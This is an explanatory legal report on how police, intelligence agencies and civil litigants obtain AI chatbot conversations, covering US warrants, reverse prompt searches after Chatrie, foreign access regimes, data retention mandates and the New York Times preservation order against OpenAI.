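The Act protects older messages less. Its text lets investigators use a subpoena or court order to get contents that are more than 180 days old, or that are held by a remote computing service, if they notify the customer. In 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, requires a warrant for the contents of emails even where the Act does not. Technology companies now commonly refuse to hand over any content without a warrant.

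### Are prompts and replies "contents"?

Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, thinks the Act plainly covers chatbots. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, she points out that American courts have treated the traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communications for more than twenty years. They have also treated search queries and text typed into website forms as contents, and a prompt is hard to distinguish from either. The Act defines contents as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, which also describes the chatbot's reply.

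Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, surveillance law specialists whom Pfefferkorn quotes, reach the same answer from the Act's legislative history. They argue that a prompt has contents "even if there is no second party or communicant", so it does not matter that only a machine reads it. In their view, an AI company is at least a remote computing service.

The argument is weakest on whether an AI company is a covered provider at all. In 2005 a federal court in New York held that the airline JetBlue was neither kind of covered provider, although customers sent it data through its website. An AI company could likewise be just a business that receives its customers' messages. But unlike an airline, a chatbot company sells processing to the public, which is close to the definition of a remote computing service, so Salgado and Pell seem right. That classification helps users less than it might seem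 to, because the Act's text requires less than a warrant for remote computing services. The warrant rule for chats therefore depends on the Fourth Amendment and company policy as well as on the Act.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is less strict than OpenAI about requiring a warrant for content. It asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant". Pfefferkorn calls this wording more ambiguous. It would at least leave xAI free to accept a subpoena.

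In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service found no federal ruling on whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories, which is the usual test for Fourth Amendment protection. The law firm Perkins Coie also calls the question open. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, considered a related question: whether a man named Heppner could claim legal privilege over material he had produced with Claude. According to the law firm O'Melveny, Rakoff relied on Anthropic's privacy policy, which reserves a right to disclose data to government authorities, and cited another decision that AI users lack "substantial privacy interests" in chats the company retains. Prosecutors will no doubt quote Rakoff's decision in Fourth Amendment disputes, but privilege protects only confidential communications between a client and a lawyer, and people can have Fourth Amendment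 rights in papers that were never privileged.

### The Homeland Security warrant to OpenAI

The first known federal search warrant for OpenAI's user data came from an investigation into several dark web sites that hosted child abuse images. Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal agency, wanted to identify the sites' administrator but had only an online username.

An undercover agent had been chatting with the administrator, who mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and its replies. In one prompt, he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The shared text was unrelated to the crimes, but OpenAI could look for it in its records.

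In September 2025 investigators obtained a warrant that identified the user by the Sherlock Holmes prompt, its approximate date of 18 April, and the replies. It demanded the user's names, account credentials, session histories, IP addresses and other identifying information for that month. *Forbes*, which uncovered the warrant, reported that it also demanded the user's other ChatGPT conversations and payment data.

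OpenAI apparently complied with the warrant by sending a spreadsheet, according to Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*. The public doesn't know what was in it. The government has arrested a suspect, but the arrest doesn't show that the spreadsheet led to him.

Pfefferkorn regards this warrant as properly limited. It sought one person, whom the affidavit linked to the sites, and a long reply from ChatGPT is very unlikely to appear word for word in a stranger's account. She also treats the agent's affidavit, which cites provisions of the Stored Communications Act, as evidence that the government thinks the Act covers OpenAI. But she concedes that he may just have copied the paragraph with those citations from his usual template for email warrants.

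The FBI has since used a warrant to get a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI, even though xAI's policy mentions subpoenas. Investigators already knew whose account they wanted. The warrant is sealed, so its legal basis is unknown.

The OpenAI warrant matters more for later cases because it suggests that the company can find an account from the words of a conversation. It could presumably find many accounts the same way. OpenAI's policy requires requests to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". The Sherlock Holmes warrant arguably met that requirement without naming an account, but a request for everyone who had asked a common question would not.

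### Reverse searches and the Chatrie case

In a reverse search, police name no suspect and demand that a company identify every user who did a certain thing. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* describes two established kinds. Police use a geofence warrant to learn which phones were in a particular area at a particular time. They use a keyword warrant to learn who searched for a particular term, such as the address of a house that later burned down.

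Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, and they eventually made up over a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. One of them led to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), which is now the main authority on reverse searches.

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Surveillance footage showed him apparently talking on a mobile phone beforehand, but police could not identify him. They obtained a warrant for data from Google's Location History, which recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within roughly 20 metres. The warrant had three steps:

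1. Google would give police anonymous location data for every phone within 150 metres of the credit union, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after it. This produced 19 devices.
2. Police would try to shorten the list, and Google would supply two hours of movements for the remaining phones, including places outside the circle. Police at first asked for data on all 19, but Google insisted on a shorter list, and they settled on nine.
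3. Police would shorten the list again, and Google would reveal who owned the phones. It named three people, including Okello Chatrie.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining Chatrie's location data was a Fourth Amendment search. The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to count. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that even a short record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic, and that the Fourth Amendment applies regardless of how much police find.

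The government also argued that the third-party doctrine applied because Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History. Kagan rejected this too. Nearly everything people do on a smartphone sends data to some company, and in her view they do not give up their privacy by doing ordinary things. She compared Location History to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

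The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to a lower court, which must consider whether there was probable cause at each step and whether the warrant described the search narrowly enough. Two justices would have held that the second and third steps were unlawful because police, rather than a judge, chose whom to look at more closely. In 2024, another federal appeals court had held that a geofence warrant was a "general" warrant, the kind of open-ended permission to search that the Fourth Amendment forbids.

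Chatrie himself will probably not benefit from the ruling. *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (NC Criminal Law, 2026) explains that courts usually admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant, even if the warrant later proves defective. The same rule could apply to the first people whom police find by searching everybody's prompts.

### A demand for everyone who typed a given prompt

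*Chatrie* does not settle whether police may ask an AI company to identify every user who asked a particular question. For example, if police in Ohio had no suspect in the poisoning of a dog with antifreeze, they might ask OpenAI for every account that, in the month before the poisoning, had asked how much antifreeze would kill a dog.

Prosecutors might first argue that users have no Fourth Amendment rights in their prompts. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, wrote that a person's Google search history still falls "squarely within the third-party doctrine", and that the Court's holding about location data did not appear to change this. Prosecutors could also draw on the majority's reasoning. Kagan wrote that users do not truly share location data in the normal sense of "wanting a third party to see or use it". A ChatGPT user does want OpenAI's computers to use the prompt, because they need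 it to produce an answer.

Defence lawyers reasonably reply that users want a machine to answer their questions, not employees to read them or police to collect them. People tell chatbots things they would never put in a search box. Best Lawyers, a lawyer directory, says users typically reason aloud in their prompts and disclose their motive and state of mind. NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers, argues that prompts are not materially different from keyword searches and deserve the same protection. But state courts are split on keyword searches. Colorado's supreme court has held that people have a privacy interest in their Google searches, and Pennsylvania's disagreed.

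The defence probably has the stronger argument. A saved chat is very like the emails and documents Kagan gave as examples of private material. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but not the reasoning, would ask instead whether the data belonged to the user. He noted that Chatrie could review, edit, export and delete his location records. Chatbot users can usually delete their chats too, so his approach might also protect those chats.

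If the Fourth Amendment applies, police would need a valid warrant, and the dispute would be over probable cause. In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) describe three tests that courts might adopt for geofence warrants. The strictest would require probable cause to believe that everyone in the area had committed the crime, which would rule out most of these warrants. A looser test, which Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested at the hearing, would require probable cause to believe that everyone there could provide evidence, as a suspect or a witness. Under the third, judges would weigh each warrant on its facts.

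Kavanaugh's test would be much harder to meet for prompts than for phones. Someone standing beside a credit union during a robbery may well have seen the robber, but a woman in Portugal who asked a chatbot about antifreeze because she was worried about her dog has no evidence to give about a poisoning in Ohio.

A search for people who asked about a common worry will always return many innocent users. Pfefferkorn put ChatGPT's users at about 800 million in October 2025. If, hypothetically, one in a million of them asked about antifreeze and dogs during the month, the search would return 800 accounts. Even if one of those accounts was the poisoner's, a randomly chosen one would have only a one in 800 chance of being his. The Sherlock Holmes warrant avoided this problem because its text was so unusual.

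Police could reduce the number by asking only for accounts that had connected from the victim's town. If that left two people, a judge might reasonably find probable cause to look at both. Prosecutors could add that OpenAI would reveal nothing about the other 800 million users, but its computers would still have to search those users' chats to find the two. Gorsuch thought the search in *Chatrie* had begun when the government made Google go through its data at the first step. Chatrie himself compared that step to a general warrant. The majority did not rule on the comparison, and later rulings on it may decide whether reverse prompt searches are ever lawful.

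In *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning*, Lopez (2026), a former Justice Department official who teaches at Georgetown, expects judges to be fairly lenient with police. Lopez points out that courts mostly rule on these searches after police have found evidence against somebody, when throwing it out might free a guilty person. The innocent people whose data police also saw are not in the courtroom. Google was sometimes stricter than judges. It objected to 3,000 warrants as too broad, and police did not pursue 2,500 of them. That suggests many of the requests were not very important, although some officers may have lacked the time to argue.

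State legislatures can set clearer limits, as Utah has done by restricting keyword warrants. A company can also change what it stores, as Google did in July 2025 when it moved Location History onto users' devices. Google says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data.

After *Chatrie*, the court orders that police use to obtain metadata and other non-content records may also no longer be enough when those records are as sensitive as location history, according to ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026). If an AI company keeps a detailed record of where a user's phone has been, police should now expect to need a warrant for it.

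### How many requests the companies receive

OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests every six months. The table gives figures for several periods since the start of 2024:

| Company and period | Content requests | Content requests that produced data | Accounts | Non-content requests | Non-content requests that produced data | Accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
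| OpenAI, January–June 2024 | 8 | 6 | 11 | 29 | 18 | 49 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 | 10 | 17 | 57 | 43 | 114 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 62 | 84 | 224 | 146 | 307 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | – | – | 620 | – | – |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 20 | 7 | 55 |

OpenAI counts the accounts whose data it disclosed, while Anthropic's figures appear to cover every account in a request. Between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026, requests to OpenAI for content rose about eighteenfold, and requests for non-content data rose about twenty-one-fold. Between the last two periods in the table, content requests nearly doubled and non-content requests almost tripled.

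The totals are still small for a company of OpenAI's size. In the second half of 2025 it disclosed content from 84 accounts, or about one in 9.5 million given its 800 million users. Google received far more geofence warrants in 2020 than the total number of requests OpenAI has received in any period in the table. Few detectives may think to ask for chats yet, and those who do can often read them on a seized phone. Pfefferkorn expects the numbers to keep rising as more police learn that OpenAI answers valid requests.

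OpenAI produced data for 62 of 75 police requests for content (83%) in the second half of 2025, compared with 65% of non-content requests. Warrants may succeed more often because a judge has already checked them. OpenAI produced data for only one of ten emergency requests, which a company can answer voluntarily.

These figures don't show which countries or agencies asked, what crimes they were investigating, or whether a request named an account or described a prompt. They also exclude conversations that police read on a suspect's phone and demands from private litigants, which OpenAI (2026) handles through a separate process. A single content request may cover one chat or several years of chats.

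OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to notify users when a government asks for their data, except where the law forbids it or in exceptional circumstances such as an emergency. OpenAI normally notifies users before it discloses anything, which gives them a chance to object in court. If a court has imposed a gag order, OpenAI notifies the user after the order expires.

### Requests from other countries

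Foreign police have more difficulty obtaining conversations because the Stored Communications Act generally stops American companies from giving content to a foreign government, though it doesn't stop them from voluntarily handing over non-content data. Foreign police traditionally request content through a mutual legal assistance treaty. A detective in Brazil, for example, asks her own government to ask the US Department of Justice, which then obtains an American warrant. This often takes months.

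The CLOUD Act of 2018 created a faster route by letting the US government make agreements under which foreign police can send orders directly to American companies. The UK's agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. Canada and the EU have also opened negotiations.

Suppose the National Crime Agency wants a month of saved ChatGPT conversations from the man in Leeds. OpenAI serves its British users from the United States, so the agency can send its order there under the UK agreement. The investigation must concern a serious crime, and the order may not target an American or anyone in the United States. The agreement covers companies that process or store computer data for the public, which seems to include chatbot providers.

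The agreement removes the American legal obstacle to answering the order, but the obligation to answer comes from British law. The CLOUD Act forbids these agreements from requiring providers to be able to decrypt data. A British technical capability notice could still require this, because it rests on a separate British statute.

The CLOUD Act also requires a provider under US jurisdiction to give American police data it controls, even if the server is abroad. Congress passed it after Microsoft refused to give investigators emails stored in Ireland. An AI company therefore can't shield its logs from a US warrant just by moving them abroad. It can sometimes ask a court to cancel the order if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and compliance would break the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States.

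OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through a separate Irish company, which requires a judge-approved order from Irish police. Other countries' police must normally go through government channels, although the company sometimes accepts their orders directly.

### Does the EU e-Evidence Regulation cover chatbots?

The e-Evidence Regulation, which began to apply on 18 August 2026, is meant to make those government channels unnecessary in most of the EU. A court in Munich can send a European Production Order straight to a provider's office or legal representative in another member state. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. For content, a judge must issue or approve the order, and the offence must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. In many cases the court must also notify the authorities where the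 provider is based, who can object.

The Regulation does not mention chatbots. It covers communications services, domain name and IP address services, and other online services that let users communicate with each other. It also covers online services that store or process data for users, if storage is a "defining component" of the service. Its preamble excludes services whose users can communicate only with the provider, unless storage is an essential part of what they offer. Online legal and accounting services are among its examples of excluded services.

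A chatbot user normally communicates only with the provider, so coverage probably depends on storage. A company could argue that people come to a chatbot for answers and that the saved history is just a convenience. That fairly describes a temporary chat or an API service with zero data retention, but it is much less convincing for an ordinary ChatGPT account, which saves chats by default, accepts uploaded files and can draw on old chats in new answers. OpenAI also introduced group chats in ChatGPT in November 2025, which let users communicate with each other.

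A European court would probably treat ChatGPT's main consumer service as covered, though this is an inference from the Regulation's definitions. An order could still conflict with American law if the US parent company held the chats. The provider could then object under the Regulation, and a court in the country that issued the order would decide whether to uphold it.

### Foreign intelligence orders under Section 702

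As renewed with changes in April 2024, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American intelligence agencies target foreigners outside the United States for foreign intelligence, without a warrant for each person, and make American providers help. A special court reviews the programme's rules each year, but no judge approves individual targets. An agency could use Section 702 to demand that an American AI company hand over the chats of an official in Tehran.

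Section 702 covers both kinds of provider in the Stored Communications Act, electronic communication services and remote computing services. In 2024 Congress extended it to other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels and restaurants. So an AI company that persuaded a court it was neither kind of provider would probably still have to comply with Section 702.

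Much of the controversy over Section 702 is about Americans who exchange emails or calls with foreign targets. The agencies collect both sides, and the FBI can later search the results for an American's name. Chatbot conversations should raise this problem less often, because there is usually no American at the other end. But a targeted official in Tehran might ask Claude to translate an email from a cousin in California, and the agency would then have the cousin's email too.

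The 2024 renewal set an expiry date of April 2026. Collection can continue after expiry under existing orders until the court's yearly approval runs out.

The companies can publish the number of national security demands they receive only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 for all of 2024. Both ranges start at zero, so outsiders can't tell whether either company received any.

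## Can a provider be made to keep conversations it would otherwise delete?

Police can obtain a chatbot conversation only while somebody still has it. To limit deletion, a government can pass a retention mandate, a law that generally requires companies to keep data about all users. Australia, the UK and China have such laws, Canada is close to passing one, and the European Union had one until its highest court struck it down. But the broadest known order to keep chatbot conversations, including their content, came from an American judge in a copyright case.

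### Retention mandates in Australia, the UK and China

| | Australia | UK | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must keep data | Phone carriers and companies that sell phone or internet connections | Any telecommunications operator that receives a retention notice | Network operators, including anyone who provides a service over a network |
| Which data | Subscriber, source, destination, time, type and location of a communication | Who communicated, when, how and where, including which internet services a device contacted | "Relevant network logs", which the law does not list |
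| How long | At least two years | Up to 12 months | At least six months |
| Is content excluded? | Yes | Yes | Not expressly |

Australia's data retention mandate, set out in the *Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979*, probably does not cover chatbots. The Office of the Communications Access Co-ordinator's *Data Retention Frequently Asked Questions for Industry* (2015) says it applies only to carriers, carriage service providers and internet service providers, and only for services that carry communications or enable others to carry them. A parliamentary committee's report on the original bill, *Application to particular services, and implementation, cost and funding arrangements*, adds that a company must have communications infrastructure in Australia to be covered. OpenAI would probably fall outside the scheme even if it opened a data centre in Sydney, because it answers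 questions rather than connecting people to a network. The responsible minister can add other kinds of service, but only temporarily unless Parliament changes the law.

The UK's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* is more flexible. The Home Secretary gives a retention notice to a particular operator, with a Judicial Commissioner's approval, and the operator may not reveal it. A notice can require a company to generate metadata it would not otherwise create. If a chatbot company counts as a telecommunications operator, as seems likely, the Home Secretary could make it keep a year's records of logins, times and IP addresses. The Home Secretary could also give a notice to the Leeds man's broadband company, whose records might then show that his laptop had contacted ChatGPT, even if OpenAI had kept nothing.

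China's *Cybersecurity Law* covers a Chinese chatbot company because it provides a service over a network. The company must record how its network runs and any security incidents, and keep the related logs for six months. It is unclear whether those logs must include prompts. China's 2023 rules on generative AI forbid providers from "unlawfully" keeping prompts that identify a user, but this ban doesn't apply when another law requires the company to keep them.

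### Why the EU's highest court rejected general retention

A 2006 EU directive required member states to make phone and internet companies keep everybody's metadata for six months to two years. An Irish campaign group challenged the directive, and the Court of Justice declared it invalid in *Digital Rights Ireland* in April 2014.

The judges accepted that old metadata could help to solve serious crimes. They objected mainly because the directive covered practically the whole population of Europe, including people with no connection to any crime. The directive also set no clear limits on which officials could see the data, did not require a court or independent body to approve access, and applied the same range of retention periods to all data, however useful it was. The court thought that metadata, taken together, could reveal people's habits, movements and relationships.

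Several governments kept similar national laws. In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), the court held that these laws could not require general retention either, even to fight serious crime. A government with objective reasons could order targeted retention, for example of data from a particular area or group of people.

In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the court allowed several exceptions. A government facing a serious threat to national security could order general retention for a limited time, subject to independent review. Governments could also require companies to keep the IP addresses behind internet connections for a limited period to fight serious crime, and to keep records of their customers' identities. Finally, they could issue a preservation order, known as a "quick freeze", for data that a company already held.

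Governments then tried and failed to stretch the national security exception. An Irish jury had convicted Graham Dwyer of murder partly on phone metadata, and in a case he brought, the court ruled in 2022 that serious crime is not the same as a threat to national security. Later that year it rejected a German law with much shorter retention periods of four weeks for location data and ten weeks for most other metadata. But it has become more lenient about IP addresses. In April 2024 it allowed general retention of them to fight even ordinary offences such as online piracy, provided that companies store them separately from other data so that nobody can use them to reconstruct a person's private life.

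A European law requiring chatbot companies to keep IP addresses might therefore survive, but one requiring them to keep every prompt almost certainly would not. In 2014 the court found that the directive had not destroyed the essence of the right to privacy because it did not let authorities learn the content of communications.

The European Commission wants to legislate on data retention again. In June 2025 it published a roadmap on police access to data, in which it promised to assess options for new EU-wide retention rules, and it consulted the public that summer. When national governments discussed the idea later that year, many wanted the rules to cover messaging apps, cloud storage and other online services, a scope that could well include chatbots.

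### One log record, field by field

Most retention mandates exclude content on the theory that metadata reveals less. Content and metadata are fairly easy to tell apart for a phone call, because the network needs only the number to connect it. But a chatbot company's computers process every word, and some of the records they create in effect summarize what the user said.

Suppose the man's question about antifreeze leaves the following record. Tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that a model reads and writes.

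| Field | Example | Classification | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account | User 48213 | Metadata | It identifies the user, as a phone number does |
| Time | 12 March, 11:40 pm | Metadata | It shows when he asked |
| Model | A general-purpose chatbot | Metadata | A model built only for medical questions would reveal more |
| Token counts | 9 in, 350 out | Metadata | They show the length of the exchange |
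| Tools called | Web search | Metadata, if the record only names the tool | The search terms are content, and a list of pages opened may be browsing history |
| Topic label | "Poisons, pets" | Content | It summarises what he asked |
| Safety flag | "Possible animal cruelty" | Probably content | It records what a classifier took the question to mean |

These classifications are inferences from definitions that legislators wrote for other technologies. The topic label is the easiest of the doubtful fields to classify, because an Australian Government explanatory memorandum gives an email's subject line as an example of content. A topic label also describes what a communication is about, although software writes it. In the UK, content includes data attached to a communication that reveals anything of its meaning, which probably covers the safety flag too. A flag containing only "yes" would be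 harder to classify, because police could learn from it that the man had said something alarming, but not that it involved animals or poison.

Token counts can also reveal something about what a conversation contains. In November 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that someone watching encrypted traffic could often tell whether a chat concerned a chosen topic from the size and timing of the packets that carried the reply. A single total for a whole reply reveals much less. But a government that required companies to log the size and time of every packet could learn the subject of a conversation while nominally collecting only metadata.

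### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

In December 2023 *The New York Times* sued OpenAI, alleging that it had copied millions of articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced them. Other news publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted to use ChatGPT's logs to show how often it reproduced their articles, and in January 2025 they asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting them. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused at that stage to order OpenAI to keep all its logs. She asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI replied that users wanted their chats deleted and that many privacy laws gave them that right.

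On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ...", even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. She explained that OpenAI still had not said whether it would keep such data without an order, and that the publishers' figures suggested it was deleting a significant volume.

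The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and most API customers, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, which OpenAI sells to large organisations and universities. It also did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because there was nothing to preserve. Whether users could still have their chats erased therefore depended on their plan or contract.

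OpenAI tried repeatedly to overturn the order. Wang refused to reconsider it three days after issuing it, but left the company free to ask again. At a hearing on 27 May, she stressed that the order was "not forever" and that the chats would not become public, according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). In its formal objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), OpenAI complained that she had disregarded the privacy decisions of hundreds of millions of users without evidence that such a broad order was necessary.

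District Judge Sidney Stein sided with Wang on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That is a fair reason to suspect that the surviving logs were a biased sample, but it does little to justify keeping every deleted chat, because a random sample would have been enough to estimate the bias. If one deleted chat in 10,000 reproduced a newspaper article, a random sample of a million would usually contain 80 to 120 such chats.

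The publishers and OpenAI eventually agreed to end the order. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty to keep newly deleted chats as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to store the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains, many of them obscure news sites, wherever the users were.

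### How a civil case produced something like a retention mandate

Unlike an ordinary preservation order, Wang's order also covered future conversations. It applied to users unconnected to the lawsuit and had no end date. In practice it worked like a retention mandate, and it went further than the mandates in Australia and the UK because it covered the content of conversations.

Under American civil procedure, a company facing a lawsuit must keep evidence that may be relevant, and a judge can enforce that duty. For a chatbot company, that evidence includes users' conversations, even ones it would otherwise delete. The users were not parties to the case, but one of them, Aidan Hunt, asked to intervene and called the preservation order a "nationwide mass surveillance program". Judge Wang rejected his request and the comparison. She was right that no government was reading the chats, but a legislature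 considering a retention law would at least have debated how long to keep such records and who could see them.

OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the stored chats, and only to meet legal obligations. A search warrant creates such an obligation, so if a user deleted a chat in June 2025, a detective with a warrant might have been able to get it in September, weeks after OpenAI would normally have erased it. The public record does not show whether any police force obtained a deleted chat this way.

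### From 20 million conversations to 108 million

The publishers also wanted to read the logs. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that they first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million and settled for 20 million. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), the 20 million were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded conversations from business and API customers. All of these conversations therefore began before Wang's preservation order.

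OpenAI then offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. He also rejected the company's privacy objection, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI complains that Wang and the *Times* both relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million conversations in another case, which suggests that one company's concession can make it harder for the next to resist.

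OpenAI removed identifying details and restricted what the publishers could copy or print. These measures protect users, but they cannot make a conversation completely anonymous, because people describe their own lives in it. In 2006 AOL published search records with numbers in place of names, and *New York Times* reporters identified one searcher from her queries.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million anonymised conversations, bringing the total to 108 million. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the additional conversations as recently discovered. They dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

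In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026), as the publishers call themselves in court, challenged a May 2025 sworn statement by an OpenAI employee that the company had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content. The publishers allege that OpenAI had already searched logs for their articles, and that it held 78 million conversations with identifying details removed. The Sherlock Holmes warrant lends their allegation some support, though finding one recent chat is much easier than searching billions of compressed ones.

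The publishers also allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began, continued deleting them after Wang's order, and took no steps to comply. The last allegation seems to conflict with the agreement both sides signed in October 2025, which refers to separate data tables that OpenAI had created in response to the order. But OpenAI may still have lost logs it should have kept, and Wang said in February 2026 that there was an "ongoing issue" about its compliance. The publishers want her to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to tell the jury that the logs contain, or would have contained, substantial copying.

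Wang told both sides to propose a timetable for their replies, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). In early November the court had still not decided whether the case needed a trial, Rijo reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

### What the EU AI Act requires companies to log

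The EU's *AI Act* also makes companies keep logs, but for a different purpose. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. These systems must automatically record events that help people spot dangerous behaviour, monitor the system in use and trace what went wrong. The companies that supply or use the systems must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems like these.

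If a recruitment firm uses Claude to build a tool that ranks CVs, that tool is probably high-risk, but an ordinary chatbot is not high-risk just because people ask it about dangerous things. The CV tool's log might record when the tool ran, which version of the model it used and whether a recruiter overruled it. The Act does not generally require the log to contain every prompt. However, for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the log must include the input that produced a match.

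The logs are meant to help companies and safety regulators check the AI system, whereas a police retention mandate requires records to be kept for investigating its users. Police could still demand the recruitment tool's log, for example to see who used it on the night somebody stole the applicants' data.

### What old records are worth, and what they cost

The murder for which Dwyer went to prison shows why police want old metadata. Elaine O'Hara disappeared in August 2012, and her remains were not found until September 2013. Investigators then used phone records from before her death to link Dwyer to mobile phones he had used to contact her. A quick freeze in September 2013 could not have preserved those records if the phone companies had already erased them.

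But such cases seem to be unusual. The Commission's 2011 evaluation of its old directive reported that about 90 percent of the data police requested was no more than six months old, and about 70 percent no more than three. A study by Germany's Max Planck Institute that year found no sign that police solved fewer crimes after the constitutional court struck down the country's data retention law. National clear-up rates could easily miss a few important cases, but they give little support to a two-year retention period.

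The argument for a general mandate is weaker still for ordinary chatbots, because it would mostly add records of people who had chosen to delete their chats or use a temporary mode. Some of them are criminals hiding evidence, but many more are probably people who asked about private matters such as a rash or a divorce.

Retention also gives thieves more to steal. If users delete chats at a steady rate, a company that keeps deleted chats for two years will hold about 24 times as many as one that keeps them for 30 days. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis calls stored conversations a concentrated, high-value target and points to a series of leaks. In January 2025, for example, security researchers found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet. Its more than a million log entries included chat histories. Excluding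 content from retained records reduces the damage from a breach but does not eliminate it. In 2024 AT&T disclosed that hackers had taken records of calls and texts for nearly all its mobile customers. The records contained no messages but showed who had been in touch with whom.

The evidence on chilling effects is suggestive but not conclusive. In a 2008 survey, about half of Germans said that because of data retention they would avoid contacting a drug counsellor, psychotherapist or marriage counsellor by phone or email. However, opponents of retention commissioned the survey, and people do not always act as they tell pollsters they would. In a 2016 study of actual behaviour, the legal scholar Jon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell noticeably after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. But those readers were reacting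 to spying by intelligence agencies, which is more frightening than a company keeping logs.

ChatGPT kept gaining users while Wang's order was in force, so the order evidently did not scare most people away. But user numbers do not measure whether people stopped asking ChatGPT about abortion, debt or an abusive husband.

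## Must an AI company report dangerous conversations to the police?

In the United States and Canada, an AI company generally has no duty to report a frightening conversation that police haven't asked for, though it may do so in an emergency. The main exception is child sexual abuse material, which American companies must report once they know about it, although the law does not require them to look for it. A company must also answer a valid disclosure order.

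### What American law allows and requires

The Stored Communications Act normally bars a provider from voluntarily giving its users' messages to the government. It makes an exception if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The provider may then disclose the messages but does not have to, even if the police ask. OpenAI received 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, up from ten in the previous six months.

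This exception also limits what a company can volunteer. Suppose a man tells Claude that he hates his old boss and sometimes imagines hitting him. If the Act covers AI companies, as seems likely, Anthropic could break the law by sending that chat to the police unless another exception applied, such as the user's consent. The emergency exception covers disclosure only to American authorities, which may be why OpenAI's warnings about users in other countries have tended to go through the FBI.

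The rule on child abuse material is stricter. A provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to police. The same law states that providers need not monitor users or search for such material. One reason is that if the government ordered the searches, a court might treat the company as the government's agent, and the Fourth Amendment would then apply to every scan.

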